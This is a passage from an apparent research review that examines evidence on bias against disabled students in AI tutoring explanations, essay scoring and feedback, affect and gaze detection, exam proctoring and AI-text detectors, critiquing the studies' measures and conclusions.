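Weissburg and colleagues conclude that bias is greatest for income and disability and smallest for sex and race. Whether their scores support this depends on which standard deviation the formula for *Z* uses. As printed, it uses the standard deviation of the group averages, not of the model's individual choices.

This removes the size of the gap from the score. If the four averages in the example were 2.18, 2.19, 2.21 and 2.22, the gaps and the standard deviation would both be ten times smaller, so every *Z* would stay the same, as would the MAB of 0.95 and the MDB of 2.53. A category with only two groups would always have an MAB of 1 and an MDB of 2, whatever the size of the difference between them.

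The scores then depend mainly on how many groups a category has and how their averages are spaced. With four groups the MDB can't exceed 2.83, while with eight it can reach 4. So unless the researchers' code departs from their formula, the finding that disability bias is larger than racial bias has no support. This problem doesn't affect the direction of the differences within a category. Those differences were also statistically significant, though with thousands of news stories even a trivial difference would be. The appendix gives the mean and standard deviation for each category, so a reader can convert the scores back to levels or grades.

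### The gap in grade levels

Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Disadvantage*, report the gap in grade levels. They invented 100 American and 100 Indian college students, each with a gender, an income, a type of college and several other attributes, and described about half of each set as "disabled" and the rest as "able-bodied". Four models then explained problems from MATH-50 and JEEBench, which is based on India's national engineering entrance exam.

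The largest overall difference appeared when GPT-4o-mini explained the entrance exam problems to the American students. Its explanations averaged grade 11.33 for able-bodied students and 10.57 for disabled ones, a gap of 0.76 grades or 0.38 standard deviations. Shortening sentences from an average of 20 words to about 17.5 would produce a gap of that size with no change in vocabulary or content. A student would hardly notice the difference, and the gap alone doesn't show that anyone received less mathematics.

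The abstract describes the bias as consistent across all four models, but the appendix results for disability are much more mixed. The table gives the difference, in standard deviations, between explanations for disabled and able-bodied students. Negative values mean that disabled students got simpler explanations.

| Model | American students, entrance exam | American students, MATH-50 | Indian students, entrance exam | Indian students, MATH-50 |
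|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.38 | −0.16 | −0.26 | −0.32 |
| GPT-4o | −0.16 | −0.32 | near 0 | −0.14 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | −0.11 | −0.05 | +0.10 | +0.14 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | +0.20 | +0.19 | +0.17 | +0.14 |

Only the two GPT-4o models matched the headline finding. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote more complex explanations for disabled students every time. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to its training in mathematical reasoning, but they didn't test whether that was the cause.

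The table also suggests which standard deviation Gupta and colleagues used. They took the MAB and MDB from the earlier paper, but their disability category has only two groups and its scores are far from 1 and 2, so they must have divided by the spread among individual results, the version that allows comparisons. By that measure, income had more significant effects than disability, while race and caste had few.

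An explanation's grade level doesn't measure how much of the solution it covers. Qwen explained the same circuit problem to a well-off, able-bodied man at one of the elite Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs) and to a poor, disabled man from a rural area at a state college. The first explanation was at grade 18.7 and the second at grade 8.4. The students differ in so many ways that disability may have contributed little to the gap. Both answers had the same limit of a few hundred words, and the simpler one used up its allowance on basic concepts, so a student who gets that version may never reach the end of the solution.

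Both versions also wrongly subtract the lamp's 100 volts from the supply's 200 to get 100 volts across the capacitor. In an alternating-current circuit the two voltages peak at different times, so the correct figure is about 173 volts. No readability formula can detect this error, so an audit that relies on one would not mark the explanations down for it.

### A label with no student behind it

One objection to these experiments is that they force the model to guess. It must suit its explanation to the student's abilities, but the prompt contains only one word about the student. A real tutor soon has a record of the student's right and wrong answers, and Weissburg and colleagues accept that their test resembles a first meeting, after which a model might correct itself.

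However, one result from Gupta and colleagues suggests that better evidence doesn't always remove the label's effect. JEEBench takes its problems from the IIT entrance exam, so a place at an IIT is strong evidence that a student can handle them. When every invented student attended an IIT, GPT-4o-mini still wrote at a grade level of 11.38 for those without a disability and 10.70 for those with one.

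The comparison labels are a weakness too. People rarely describe a student as "able-bodied" or "neurotypical" unless disability is already the topic, so a model may react to the unusual wording as well as to the meaning. A better baseline would be the same prompt with no label.

It is also unclear how often a label reaches a tutor. A student may mention a diagnosis, or the school's software may pass it on. Education Week (2026) notes that learning-management systems can add background characteristics to a model's prompt, and that the model treats everything there as relevant, whereas a teacher can disregard what doesn't matter. The effect extends beyond explanations, since *Marked Pedagogies* (2026) reports that a learning-disability label changes feedback on essays.

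Weissburg et al. and Gupta et al. tested general-purpose models, not tutoring products. A company such as Khan Academy adds its own instructions to the underlying model, which could reduce the effect or make it worse. The results show that models respond differently depending on the label, but neither study involved students, so they don't show whether any disabled student has learned less as a result.

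### Auditing whole conversations

A single explanation is also a small part of tutoring. A good tutor finds the mistake, holds back the answer and suggests a next step. An AI tutor could do these things worse for some students even if it writes at the same grade level for everyone. *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) audits these teaching moves.

The study started with 907 mathematics questions and up to 500 each in physics and chemistry. Five models acted as tutors. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, always played the student, with instructions to behave like an unmotivated eighth- or ninth-grader who makes plausible mistakes and responds to hints. Each tutor went through the same question with this simulated student several times, and only the description of the student changed, for example from "native-born" to "immigrant". The descriptions covered gender, immigration, first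 language and family income, but not disability.

Another language model then judged every turn by the tutor on five points:

- whether it identified the student's mistake
- whether it avoided giving away the answer
- whether it broke the problem into steps
- whether it gave the student something concrete to do next
- whether it corrected the student without discouragement or false praise

On a sample of 180 turns, the judge's agreement with three human annotators ranged from 0.79 to 1.00, where 1 is perfect. The researchers also counted turns, words and questions.

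Zhao and colleagues measured bias by comparing the two conversations about each question and ranking the differences by size. The result, *r*, is 0 if the differences balance out and 1 or −1 if they all favour the same group. The researchers treat an *r* above 0.10 or below −0.10 as meaningful.

In mathematics, the largest differences were in how the tutors broke problems into steps and suggested what to do next. In physics and chemistry, the differences were mostly in the tone of corrections, where *r* averaged as much as 0.29 for one tutor. First language and immigration produced larger gaps than gender or income. An audit of reading level alone would probably have missed most of these differences.

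More capable tutors were not fairer. Qwen 2.5 7B exceeded the 0.10 threshold in seven of 12 combinations of subject and student characteristic, and Llama 3.1 8B in only one. The researchers rank Llama as the weakest tutor and also call it the smallest, although Qwen is smaller. But Llama was not reliably fair. When the tutor received only a name that suggested the student's gender and ethnicity, Llama's average *r* reached 0.21, the highest of any tutor.

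Training a model specifically to tutor didn't remove the bias either. TutorRL-7B is a version of Qwen 2.5 7B with extra training in teaching. Its physics corrections were more even in tone than Qwen's (*r* fell from 0.29 to 0.16), but it was less even in spotting mistakes (*r* rose from 0.15 to 0.21), which a developer who checked only tone would have missed.

Some of these figures are probably too high. The researchers average the size of *r* and ignore its sign, so chance differences add up instead of cancelling out. GPT-5-mini was expensive to run and answered only 150 questions each in physics and chemistry. On that many questions, a fair tutor would average about 0.08 by chance, or about 0.13 if only 50 of the pairs differed. The comparison between GPT-5-mini and the other tutors, which mostly answered three times as many questions, is therefore less reliable than it looks.

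*HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) gives the broader finding some support. It reran the ranking task from *LLMs are Biased Teachers* on newer models and converted the results to a fairness score from 0 to 1. A Llama model with three billion parameters scored 0.87, compared with 0.43 for Claude 4 and 0.25 for the reasoning model o4-mini. An even smaller Llama scored 0.20, so small models aren't reliably fair either. A weak model can also look fair because the student's description has little effect on its output. The rerun covered gender and ethnicity but not disability.

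### What a disability version would need

Adding "disabled" to the list of descriptions in EduFair-Bench would not be enough, because some differences in tutoring are desirable for disability, while the ideal result for gender or immigration is no difference. If a student with ADHD asks for one step at a time, a good tutor will take more turns and write shorter messages. A test that counts every difference as bias would lower the tutor's score for providing this accommodation.

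An audit can separate the effect of the diagnosis from that of the request by running each question four ways: with no information about the student, with the diagnosis alone, with the request alone ("please give me one step at a time"), and with both. A fair tutor follows the request whether or not a diagnosis comes with it. If the tutor skips the reasoning or moves to an easier problem only when "I have ADHD" is added to the same request, it is responding to the label.

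*Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026) audited the advice a model gives to autistic people. It listed 12 documented stereotypes about autism, measured how the model's advice changed when a user displayed each one, and then checked whether disclosing autism changed the advice in the same way. A similar audit of a tutoring model could compare its responses to "I have dyslexia" and "I am behind in maths". If both produce the same simplified lesson, the model is treating dyslexia as low ability in mathematics.

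The audit would also need to name particular disabilities, because pooling them under "disabled" would hide problems specific to some of them. *AccessEval* (2025) compared answers to general questions, not tutoring, across nine kinds of disability. Mentioning a mobility impairment lowered answer quality by more than 42%, one of the largest drops, while mentioning a hearing impairment caused the largest shift towards negative language.

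A test of indirect cues to dyslexia would have to use something like characteristic spelling errors or a line from a school record, because names can hint at gender or ethnicity but not at dyslexia. The scoring would also need to change. Judges could check whether both versions of a lesson contain the same steps, reach the same final problem and provide what the student asked for, instead of comparing reading levels. Special education teachers and disabled students would be better placed to set those standards than the three annotators for EduFair-Bench, who were all researchers in AI for education. Simulating the student is harder, because a model instructed to act dyslexic may just reproduce a stereotype.

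The 2026 studies each cover part of this. Gupta and colleagues include disability, but they tested models from 2024 and 2025 and used a single "disabled" label. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (2026) uses more recent models and distinguishes changes in the surface of a response from changes in its structure, which is close to the distinction between shorter sentences and missing content, but it isn't an audit of tutoring. There is even less evidence on products already in schools. Zhao and colleagues cite one 2025 audit that found demographic bias in a commercial tutor, and their benchmark could be run on other commercial tutors if vendors allowed it.

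## Scoring and feedback on students' writing

In the experiments on explanations, the models received little information about the student beyond a label. Software that assesses writing also has the student's text, so a dyslexic student's spelling can lower the mark even if nobody has mentioned dyslexia. If the diagnosis has been mentioned, it may also change the feedback.

### How a language model takes in a misspelled word

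Language models work with tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. Byte pair encoding, a common method for building the vocabulary, starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in a large body of text. A frequent word such as "necessary" ends up as a single token, while the software has to assemble a rare string such as "nesasery" from smaller pieces, perhaps "nes", "as" and "ery".

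The token for "necessary" appears in many training sentences, from which the model learns how people use the word. The three pieces of the misspelling also appear in unrelated words, so the model has to infer the intended word from their order and the rest of the sentence. It often can, because its training text contains many typing errors. But spelling by sound, which is common in dyslexia, produces strings that rarely appear in published text, and a student may spell one word three ways in the same essay. Other misspellings cause no unusual split because they produce a different ordinary word, as when a child writes "exited" for "excited".

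Even older models could interpret some misspelled words. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) reproduces ChatGPT's comments from May 2024 on a third-grader's space story, which Hardy used in a small test of racial bias. ChatGPT correctly read "exited" as "excited" and "finnaly" as "finally", but its comments on capital letters just listed spelling mistakes again.

### How closely software agrees with human markers

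Most of Hardy's paper is a meta-analysis that pools 890 results from eight earlier studies. These studies used language models to score school students' short answers to the same ten questions, five on science and five on reading passages. Each result measures how closely one model's scores on one question matched human markers' scores.

The measure is quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (average squared difference between the two sets of scores) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

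A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Squaring the differences between scores makes large errors count for more. If the average squared difference expected by chance is 1.0, software that is one point out on 30 of 100 answers gets a κ of 0.70, while software that is two points out on only ten of them gets 0.60.

Agreement was lower on the reading questions, which depend more on meaning, than on the science questions. Hardy estimates the drop at 0.21 on a transformed scale, which would lower a scorer's κ from 0.70 on science to about 0.58 on reading. Hardy warns that only the direction of such estimates is reliable.

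The hardest question for the models asked students to name a character trait of a girl called Rose and support it with a detail from the story. Human markers agreed almost perfectly (0.97), while the best automated system reached 0.73 and GPT-4 only 0.50. Hardy tried the task on several models, which often treated "frustrated" or "helping" as lasting traits when the words described what Rose felt or did in one scene. Such mistakes give students credit they haven't earned, which can hide a struggling reader's need for help. A lenient reading tutor can do the same when it accepts "house" for "horse".

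How developers set up the software seems to matter a great deal. The largest study, which supplied 360 of the 890 results, gave the models only written instructions, and its median κ was 0.45. Two studies that trained models on marked answers to each question had medians of 0.74 and 0.76. The dataset has 1,000 to 1,500 marked answers per question. A teacher who types a new question into an AI tutor has no marked answers, so the tutor has to rely on instructions alone.

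Hardy's meta-analysis covers students' writing in general. It has no separate results for dyslexic students and doesn't compare well-spelled answers with misspelled ones. The most relevant finding is that agreement was highest for models with a medium-sized vocabulary. Hardy suggests that a small vocabulary splits unusual spellings into too many pieces, while a very large one contains rare tokens that the model has barely learned. This explanation is plausible, but the estimate is only just distinguishable from zero, and models with different vocabularies also differ in other ways.

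The models in the meta-analysis are also old. The newest are from 2025, and many of the results come from BERT, a small model from 2018, and its relatives. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) is more favourable, reporting that the best models can come close to human scoring of complex writing when they follow the marking criteria closely. *Inside the Scorer* (2026) cites some studies in which models' essay scores passed detailed statistical checks, and others that found demographic bias or accuracy that varied with the type of writing and the writer's level.

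### Tests on misspelled writing and on disabled students' writing

The best evidence that misspelling need not lower a score comes from Walsh and Ivan's *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (2026). They randomly changed letters in 545 short answers from a test of skills such as teamwork and problem-solving, then rescored the answers with a system built on GPT-5 models. Altering 30% of characters puts an error in about five in six five-letter words, but the average score fell only from 3.11 to 2.98 on a five-point scale. It dropped sharply only at 40%, to 2.24, when the text was close to gibberish.

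Random errors are harder to undo than human ones in one respect, because they follow no pattern. But they rarely turn one real word into another, as a student does by writing "form" for "from". They also leave word choice and sentence structure unchanged, whereas a dyslexic student may avoid words that are hard to spell and write less. The test-takers were students in business, engineering, health and medicine programmes, not children. Walsh and Ivan had also designed their scorer to ignore spelling, so the result shows that this is possible, but a tutoring product's developers may not have tried to do it.

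A few studies have tested automated scoring on disabled students' writing. *Comparing Human and Automated Essay Scoring for Prospective Graduate Students* (2016) used essays from the Graduate Record Examination, a US admissions test, by people with and without learning disabilities or ADHD. On average, the scoring software and the human markers gave similar scores in every group, although the groups differed in essay length and spelling errors. This is reassuring, but graduate school applicants are unusually successful, and large errors in both directions can cancel out in an average.

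*Automated text evaluation can monitor growth in written expression* (2020) examined ten-minute pieces of writing by 33 students with learning disabilities in grades 3 to 9, collected in the autumn and again in the spring, and concluded that open-source software could track their progress. Tracking progress is easier than marking fairly, though, because a scorer that always marks a student too low can still detect improvement.

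Yang, Raković and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring*, tested nine scoring methods, all older than today's chatbots, on 20,626 essays by US students in grades 6 to 12. They checked for bias related to disability, sex, race, family income and whether the student was a native English speaker, and found it most often for family income.

No one seems to have tested a current language model on dyslexic children's writing yet. Yang and colleagues used essays from PERSUADE, a public collection that records whether each writer had a disability. Those essays would allow a first attempt, although the collection doesn't record which disability a writer had.

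Any such test would need a better measure than agreement with human markers. If markers give lower scores for ideas because of poor spelling, software that reproduces their scores perfectly will be just as unfair.

### When an unusual answer goes to a person

In Texas's spring 2024 reading and language arts tests, software alone scored about 72% of 9.7 million written answers, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*. Developers train the software on marked answers to each question, and it combines measures of spelling, grammar and meaning. The agency checked the software's accuracy by sex, race, family income and whether students were still learning English, but not for students in special education. An earlier trial on 2023 answers compared results only by sex and race, according to ESC Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts*.

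If an answer contains too many words that weren't in the software's training data, an expert human marker scores it instead. This safeguard is especially relevant to dyslexic students. The final version of the software flagged about 65,000 answers for unfamiliar words. The experts gave zero to between 97% and 100% of them, depending on the question, and the agency's report suggests that Texas could consider no longer sending such answers to people.

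Many of those answers were presumably random typing, so the high share of zeros doesn't mean much for a child who made a real attempt. On one third-grade reading question, about 1% of 12,618 flagged answers earned credit, or roughly 125 children. Texas automatically gives a zero to answers in the categories it doesn't send to people. If it handled these flagged answers the same way, those children would lose their marks without anyone reading what they wrote.

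Families and schools can ask for a human rescore. Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* reports that the Dallas school district submitted about 450 third-grade tests and that 85% came back with a higher score. Nearly 40% went up by four points or more on an essay worth ten. The district chose which tests to submit, so these rates are weak evidence about the average test, and the published figures don't show how many of the children had disabilities. In December 2025 Texas began automatically sending essays for human rescoring when a student is one point short of the next performance level, according to Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*. A student left two points short by a misjudged essay does not get an automatic rescore.

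### The same essay with one added sentence

A writing tutor comments on a student's draft as well as scoring it, and a disability label can affect those comments. *Marked Pedagogies* tested this on 600 eighth-grade essays from the PERSUADE collection. Half were letters to a principal about compulsory community service, and half argued that a face-like shape on Mars is a natural landform.

The researchers asked four models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two versions of Llama 3) to act as a middle-school English teacher and write the comments on each essay that would best address the student's needs. They then repeated the request with one added sentence saying that the student had a learning disability designation. This produced 2,400 sets of comments with the label and 2,400 without it, on the same essays.

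To find out which words the label made more or less common, they calculated a log-odds difference for each word:

difference = ln(odds of the word with the label) − ln(odds of the word without it)

A word's odds are its count divided by the count of all other words. Suppose "try" made up 300 of 50,000 words with the label and 150 of 50,000 without it. Its odds would double, a difference of 0.70 in log odds. Dividing this by its standard error, about 0.10 here, gives a z-score of 7, and any z-score above 1.96 or below −1.96 is statistically significant. The method also gives every word a starting count based on how common it is in the two sets combined, which keeps rare words from producing large differences by chance.

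The researchers removed very common words and words about the essay topics, merged near-synonyms, and kept words that were significant for more than one model. The table roughly groups the top 20 words in each direction.

| | More common with the label | Less common with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Tone and suggestions | great, let's, you, we, help, try, remember, start | consider, feel, seems, how, directly, rephrasing, revising, providing |
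| Subject of the comment | easier, clearer, shorter, simpler, long, break down, follow, understand, reader | argument, reasoning, analysis, support, statement, specific, address, benefit |
| Checks and judgements | check, catch, careful | vague, abrupt, compelling, formal |

"Spelling" isn't on the list, but it is on the lists for low-achieving students and English learners. Seven of the 20 words that became more common, including "great", "try" and "let's", are also on the list for students described as unmotivated. The models seem to have treated a learning disability partly as a lack of confidence or effort.

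### How much the comments changed

To measure the size of the shift, the researchers calculated what share of the words in each set of comments came from the list of 20, again leaving out very common words and topic words. This share, which they call the concentration, averaged 3.3% without the label and about 6.6% with it.

About one counted word in 30 came from the list without the label, and about one in 15 with it. If a comment has 30 words and half of them count, a student without the label would see one listed word in every second comment, and a student with the label would see one in every comment. The paper's main example praises a "great start" and advises splitting a sentence into shorter ones so that the argument is easier to follow. About a third of its content words are on the list, and a typical comment changed far less than this example.

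Still, the share doubled. Telling the models that a student was learning English raised the share of words on that list by 78%. Names alone had a weaker and less consistent effect. Names associated with girls or with students who aren't white slightly raised the share of learning-disability words, even though the prompt mentioned no disability.

### Simpler wording or lower expectations

*Marked Pedagogies* interprets the pattern as lowered expectations, with models simplifying the task for students with learning disabilities instead of challenging them. The word counts only partly support this interpretation.

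The researchers picked the 20 words because they were more common in the labelled comments, and then counted them in those same comments. The share was bound to rise, so the statistical significance of the rise adds no evidence. A fairer test would pick the words from half of the essays and count them in the other half. The rise would probably be somewhat smaller but wouldn't disappear, because chance is unlikely to double a share across thousands of sets of comments. When the researchers analysed the two essay topics separately, 63% to 72% of the top words for labels about learning needs or motivation matched between the topics.

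The four models are also much less advanced than those now in use. The paper argues that larger models won't solve the problem by themselves, but this experiment doesn't show how a 2026 model would respond to the same sentence. The sentence is also very vague, since a learning disability could mean dyslexia, which affects writing directly, or dyscalculia, which mostly doesn't. The instructions asked the models to address the student's needs but gave them no other information about those needs.

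The biggest difficulty is that word counts can't separate plain language from an easier task. Imagine that Leila, an invented dyslexic eighth-grader, writes in her letter to the principal that community service should be compulsory because it is good for people. She gives no example, although the assignment asks for one. Here are three comments she might get:

| Comment | Wording | What Leila has to add |
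|---|---|---|
| "This claim is vague. Consider providing a specific example to support your reasoning." | Academic | An example |
| "Who is it good for? Tell me about one person." | Plain | An example |
| "Great start! Try making this sentence shorter." | Plain | Nothing |

Neither of the two plain comments contains "vague", "specific" or "reasoning", so a count of the words that became less common would not distinguish them, even though only one prompts the student for the missing example. Feedback made up mostly of comments like "Who is it good for?" would be a reasonable accommodation, whereas feedback that mostly praised the start and asked for shorter sentences would set a lower standard for the student. The paper's examples look more like the latter, but confirming this would require reading a random sample of comments and recording what each one asks the student to do.

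There is a similar problem with praise. The researchers link the friendlier tone to earlier findings that teachers give students from minority groups more praise and less criticism. A student whose work has been heavily corrected for years may benefit from encouragement, provided the feedback still includes criticism. No student revised an essay in this experiment, so it can't show whether the labelled comments led to worse writing.

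### Telling an accommodation from a lowered standard

An accommodation doesn't change the expected standard, so a teacher first has to decide what that standard is. The University of Greater Manchester's *Inclusive Marking Guidelines for Disabled Students* uses the term "competence standard" for the defined level of knowledge and skill that every student must demonstrate to pass. For Leila's letter, the standard is to take a position and support it with examples. It doesn't include writing long sentences, and it includes spelling only if the teacher is marking that too.

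The same change can therefore be an accommodation in one assignment and a lowered standard in another.

| Change | Accommodation if | Lowered standard if |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring spelling | The mark is for ideas | The mark is for spelling |
| Short, plain comments | They cover the same problems in the draft | They leave out problems with the argument |
| One problem at a time | The other problems come up in later drafts | The other problems never come up |
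| Advice to shorten sentences | Any student with that sentence would get it | Only the label prompts it |
| More praise | It comes with criticism | It replaces criticism |

Texas gives each essay one score for ideas and another for conventions such as spelling and grammar, so a marker can overlook spelling errors when scoring ideas and still count them in the conventions score. The two scores aren't fully independent, because an essay that gets zero for ideas automatically gets zero for conventions.

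Working on one problem at a time is the hardest change to judge. It is often good teaching, especially for a student who would give up at the sight of 20 comments. But if the tutor starts with sentence length and Leila moves on to the next assignment after one draft, she never learns that her letter needed an example. Her teacher could catch this if the tutor kept a list of the problems it had found, including those it hadn't mentioned to Leila.

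A teacher can also run a rough check by submitting the same essay with and without the label and comparing the changes the tool recommends. Each version needs more than one run, because the models in this experiment produced different comments each time, even with identical instructions. The check works only if the teacher controls what information the tool has about the student. As *Marked Pedagogies* points out, most platforms don't disclose how they instruct the model, and a platform connected to school records may add the label without telling the teacher.

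## Software that judges attention, emotion and honesty

The AI tutors described so far judge what a student produces, such as an answer, a reading or an essay. Some also use a camera, a microphone or a log of clicks to try to judge whether the student is bored, frustrated or paying attention. Schools and exam providers use related software to look for cheating. All of this software compares a student with what is typical, which is a poor guide to students whose disability affects how they look, move, speak or write.

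### How a tutor decides that a student is bored

In *An evaluation of an adaptive learning system based on multimodal affect recognition*, Standen, Brown and colleagues (2020) tested a system called MaTHiSiS with students who have intellectual disabilities. The diagnosis requires an IQ below 70 and significant difficulty with daily living skills, both beginning before adulthood. MaTHiSiS uses separate models to analyse the student's face, gaze, posture and voice, how the tablet moves, and how the student uses the exercises, including the time taken and the number of tries.

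Each model estimates the probability that the student is engaged, bored or frustrated. The system averages these estimates with equal weight and acts on the state with the highest average. It responds to boredom with harder work and to frustration with easier work. If either state persists, it may switch to different material.

Imran, an invented autistic twelve-year-old, listens best when he looks at the floor, and his face doesn't move much. With three of the models running, his estimates might look like this:

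| Source | Engaged | Bored | Frustrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Gaze | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Use of the exercises | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average of all three | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Average without gaze | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The tutor classifies Imran as bored and gives him harder work, although he was working steadily. MaTHiSiS can exclude a data source that doesn't suit a particular student, and without gaze data it would keep the difficulty the same. But someone has to know that Imran's gaze is misleading and record this in his profile.

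Standen and colleagues describe iTalk2Learn, a fractions tutor for children aged eight to twelve, which analyses speech to decide when to give feedback and what kind. Another system changes how it presents material when a student's eye movements suggest that they are taking in little of it. Some systems only show the teacher which students seem disengaged, and the teacher decides what to do.

### What researchers have measured

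Researchers have measured some of these errors on autistic children. *Toward Gaze Target Detection in Young Autistic Children* (Deng, Kosloski and colleagues, 2025) used 59 video recordings of play sessions with a clinician. Annotators marked what the child was looking at in 16,582 frames, and the child was looking at an adult's face in only 6.6% of them.

The researchers then tried two models, Sharingan and GazeLLE, that had been trained on non-autistic children. In the 3,364 test frames, the children looked at an adult's face 206 times. The published scores imply that Sharingan flagged about 377 such looks, of which 165 were real, and GazeLLE flagged about 349, of which 135 were real. After further training on autistic children, Sharingan flagged about 195, of which 151 were real.

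The models made autistic children look more sociable than they were, the opposite of the usual worry about averted gaze. This error could still harm a student. In one published example, a child is absorbed in an object but the model places his gaze on the clinician's face, so an AI tutor tracking attention to the task would count him as distracted. The results can't show how much of the error came from autism, because the test included no non-autistic children and the extra training also adapted the models to the room and the camera.

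Averted gaze is also far from universal among autistic people. In *Video-based Analysis Reveals Atypical Social Gaze in People with Autism Spectrum Disorder* (2024), autistic people with a clinical rating of atypical gaze looked at an examiner 41% of the time on average, compared with 68% for autistic people without that rating and 67% for non-autistic people. A tutor that relaxed its gaze threshold for everyone with an autism diagnosis would do so unnecessarily for some of them. However, the study measured gaze at an examiner, which is a different task from looking at a screen.

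The main difficulty with faces is interpreting their expressions. In *Towards the automatic detection of social biomarkers in autism spectrum disorder*, software tracked the faces of 37 autistic and 43 non-autistic adults equally well, with 99% of frames usable in both groups. But in *Imitation and recognition of facial emotions in autism*, software scored autistic adults as slower and less precise than non-autistic adults at imitating facial expressions.

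*Mismatching Expressions* found that such differences had no consistent direction. Autistic people moved some parts of the face more for some emotions and less for others. A developer could correct the estimate of Callum's multiplication by raising the slip rate, but no single correction would work for faces.

These systems work poorly on children in general. *Whose Face Is It Anyway?* (2026) tested five emotion models trained on adults. All five did badly on children, and on spontaneous video they were barely better than chance. *Hugging Rain Man* (2024) found that models trained on adults to detect facial muscle movements also did poorly on autistic children, though their age may explain part of that.

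Better training data seems to help. *A Hybrid Deep Learning Framework for Emotion Recognition in Children with Autism* (2025) reports 90% agreement with expert labels for a system tuned to autistic children. But software that matches expert labels also reproduces the experts' mistakes, as essay-marking software does.

The concern about voice analysis rests on argument and interviews. In *I Hadn't Thought About That*, Rizvi, Bolds and colleagues (2025) cite warnings that voice-analysis software may classify autistic speech as "monotonous" and that hiring software may take a lack of eye contact for a lack of confidence. They also interviewed 16 people who build human-like AI. Nearly all had overlooked what users and other developers might conclude from their systems about how people should communicate. This evidence makes it plausible that an AI tutor would mistake flat intonation for boredom,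 but it doesn't show how often that would happen.

A student with ADHD who fidgets, looks around and clicks quickly may also be following the lesson. The gaze and face measurements above come from research on autism, so they can't show how often an AI tutor would mistake this behaviour for distraction.

### Exams that flag movement and gaze

Remote proctoring software records students through a webcam during an online exam and flags behaviour that might indicate cheating. The *ExamSoft Integrity Guidelines* (2023) of the National Association of Parliamentarians, a US body for experts in meeting procedure, list what can trigger a flag. They forbid candidates to gesture, write with pen and paper, lean away from the screen or leave their seat for any reason, even to use the toilet.

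Taken literally, these rules would flag candidates with tics, candidates with ADHD who keep shifting position, candidates with a bowel condition, and dyslexic candidates who make notes on paper. The sheet covers one exam for adults and shows what counts as suspicious, but it doesn't show how many disabled candidates face accusations. An exam provider could find out by comparing its flags with its records of accommodations.

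Some providers have a person review the recordings. Proctors review every session of the Duolingo English Test, an online language exam, according to *AI-assisted Gaze Detection for Proctoring Online Exams* (2024). The software plots the test-taker's gaze to help proctors find moments when the test-taker looked away from the screen, and the proctors judge what those moments mean.

A recording shows that a student looked away, but it may not show why. Suppose 1,000 honest students sit an exam, and 50 of them often look away because of a disability. The software flags 20 of those 50 and 38 of the other 950. A reviewer then clears 90% of the 38, because a doorbell or a dropped pen explains the movement, but only half of the 20, because nothing in the recording explains theirs. The review reduces the false accusations from 58 to about 14, but the disabled students' share of them rises from about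 a third to about 70%.

These numbers are invented, and a reviewer who knew about each student's accommodations might clear nearly everyone. A live proctor can also ask students what they are doing. Wayne State University's *Webcam proctoring guidelines and standards* permits a person to watch and assist students by webcam during an exam, but prohibits AI cheating detection unless the provost's office has approved an exception and the tool has proved necessary for accreditation.

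### Detectors of AI-written text

AI-text detectors score how likely it is that a language model wrote a document. Developers rarely disclose what the score depends on. AI text is often associated with low perplexity, meaning the next word is easy to predict, and low burstiness, meaning sentences vary little in length and structure. Clinical descriptions of autistic language include "formal", "repetitive" and "pedantic", words that could also describe a chatbot's prose.

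*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) describes an autistic student whose professor falsely accused her of using AI. The student called her own writing "formulaic". The paper also mentions a professor who was accused of using AI to write emails and attributed the accusation to being autistic.

To test whether such cases reflect a pattern, they ran 59,947 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019. Some came from 13 forums about autism, where most posters said they were autistic, and the rest from 12 general forums with similar kinds of personal stories. The detector flagged 1.9% of posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. Posts from the autism forums tended to be shorter, and the detector flagged short posts more often. When the researchers dropped posts under 300 words and cut the rest to that length, the rates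 were 1.7% and 1.2%.

The difference is statistically significant but small, at four or five extra flags per 1,000 posts. The overall rate matters more to a student. If errors were independent, a student who handed in 20 assignments a year would have a 32% chance of at least one false flag at the 1.9% rate, and a 26% chance at 1.5%. Errors probably cluster, though, because a student whose style triggers the detector once will keep writing that way.

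Chambers and Kelley suspect that the true gap is larger, since some people in the general forums were surely autistic too. However, the forums also differed in topic, which could account for part of the gap. The detector is seven years old, and the study used Reddit posts rather than school essays. Lower perplexity and burstiness were expected to explain the gap, but both were slightly higher in posts from the autism forums.

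*Style as a Confound* (2026) isolates the effect of style better, though it studied academic writing by non-native English speakers, not disabled students. It compared 135,389 documents before and after professional editing, so the author and content stayed the same. For seven of 13 detectors, editing changed the scores enough to matter in practice. It lowered the AI score on some detectors and raised it on others. If Leila, the dyslexic eighth-grader, ran her letter through a grammar checker as an accommodation, its AI score might change.

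Human review is a weak safeguard here because an AI detector gives the reviewer only a score, whereas a plagiarism checker shows the passage a student may have copied. Chambers and Kelley cite research showing that people are no better than software at recognizing AI text, and often worse. They also describe a university admissions officer whose signs of an AI-written essay closely resembled descriptions of autistic storytelling.

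Earlier drafts or a document's edit history would give a teacher better evidence. Asking the student to explain the essay can also help, although an autistic student who struggles to speak under pressure may look guilty. Some writers have already changed how they write. In the preface to *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), Rizvi, who is neurodivergent, describes deliberately using simpler language to sound more "human".

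### The EU ban on inferring emotions

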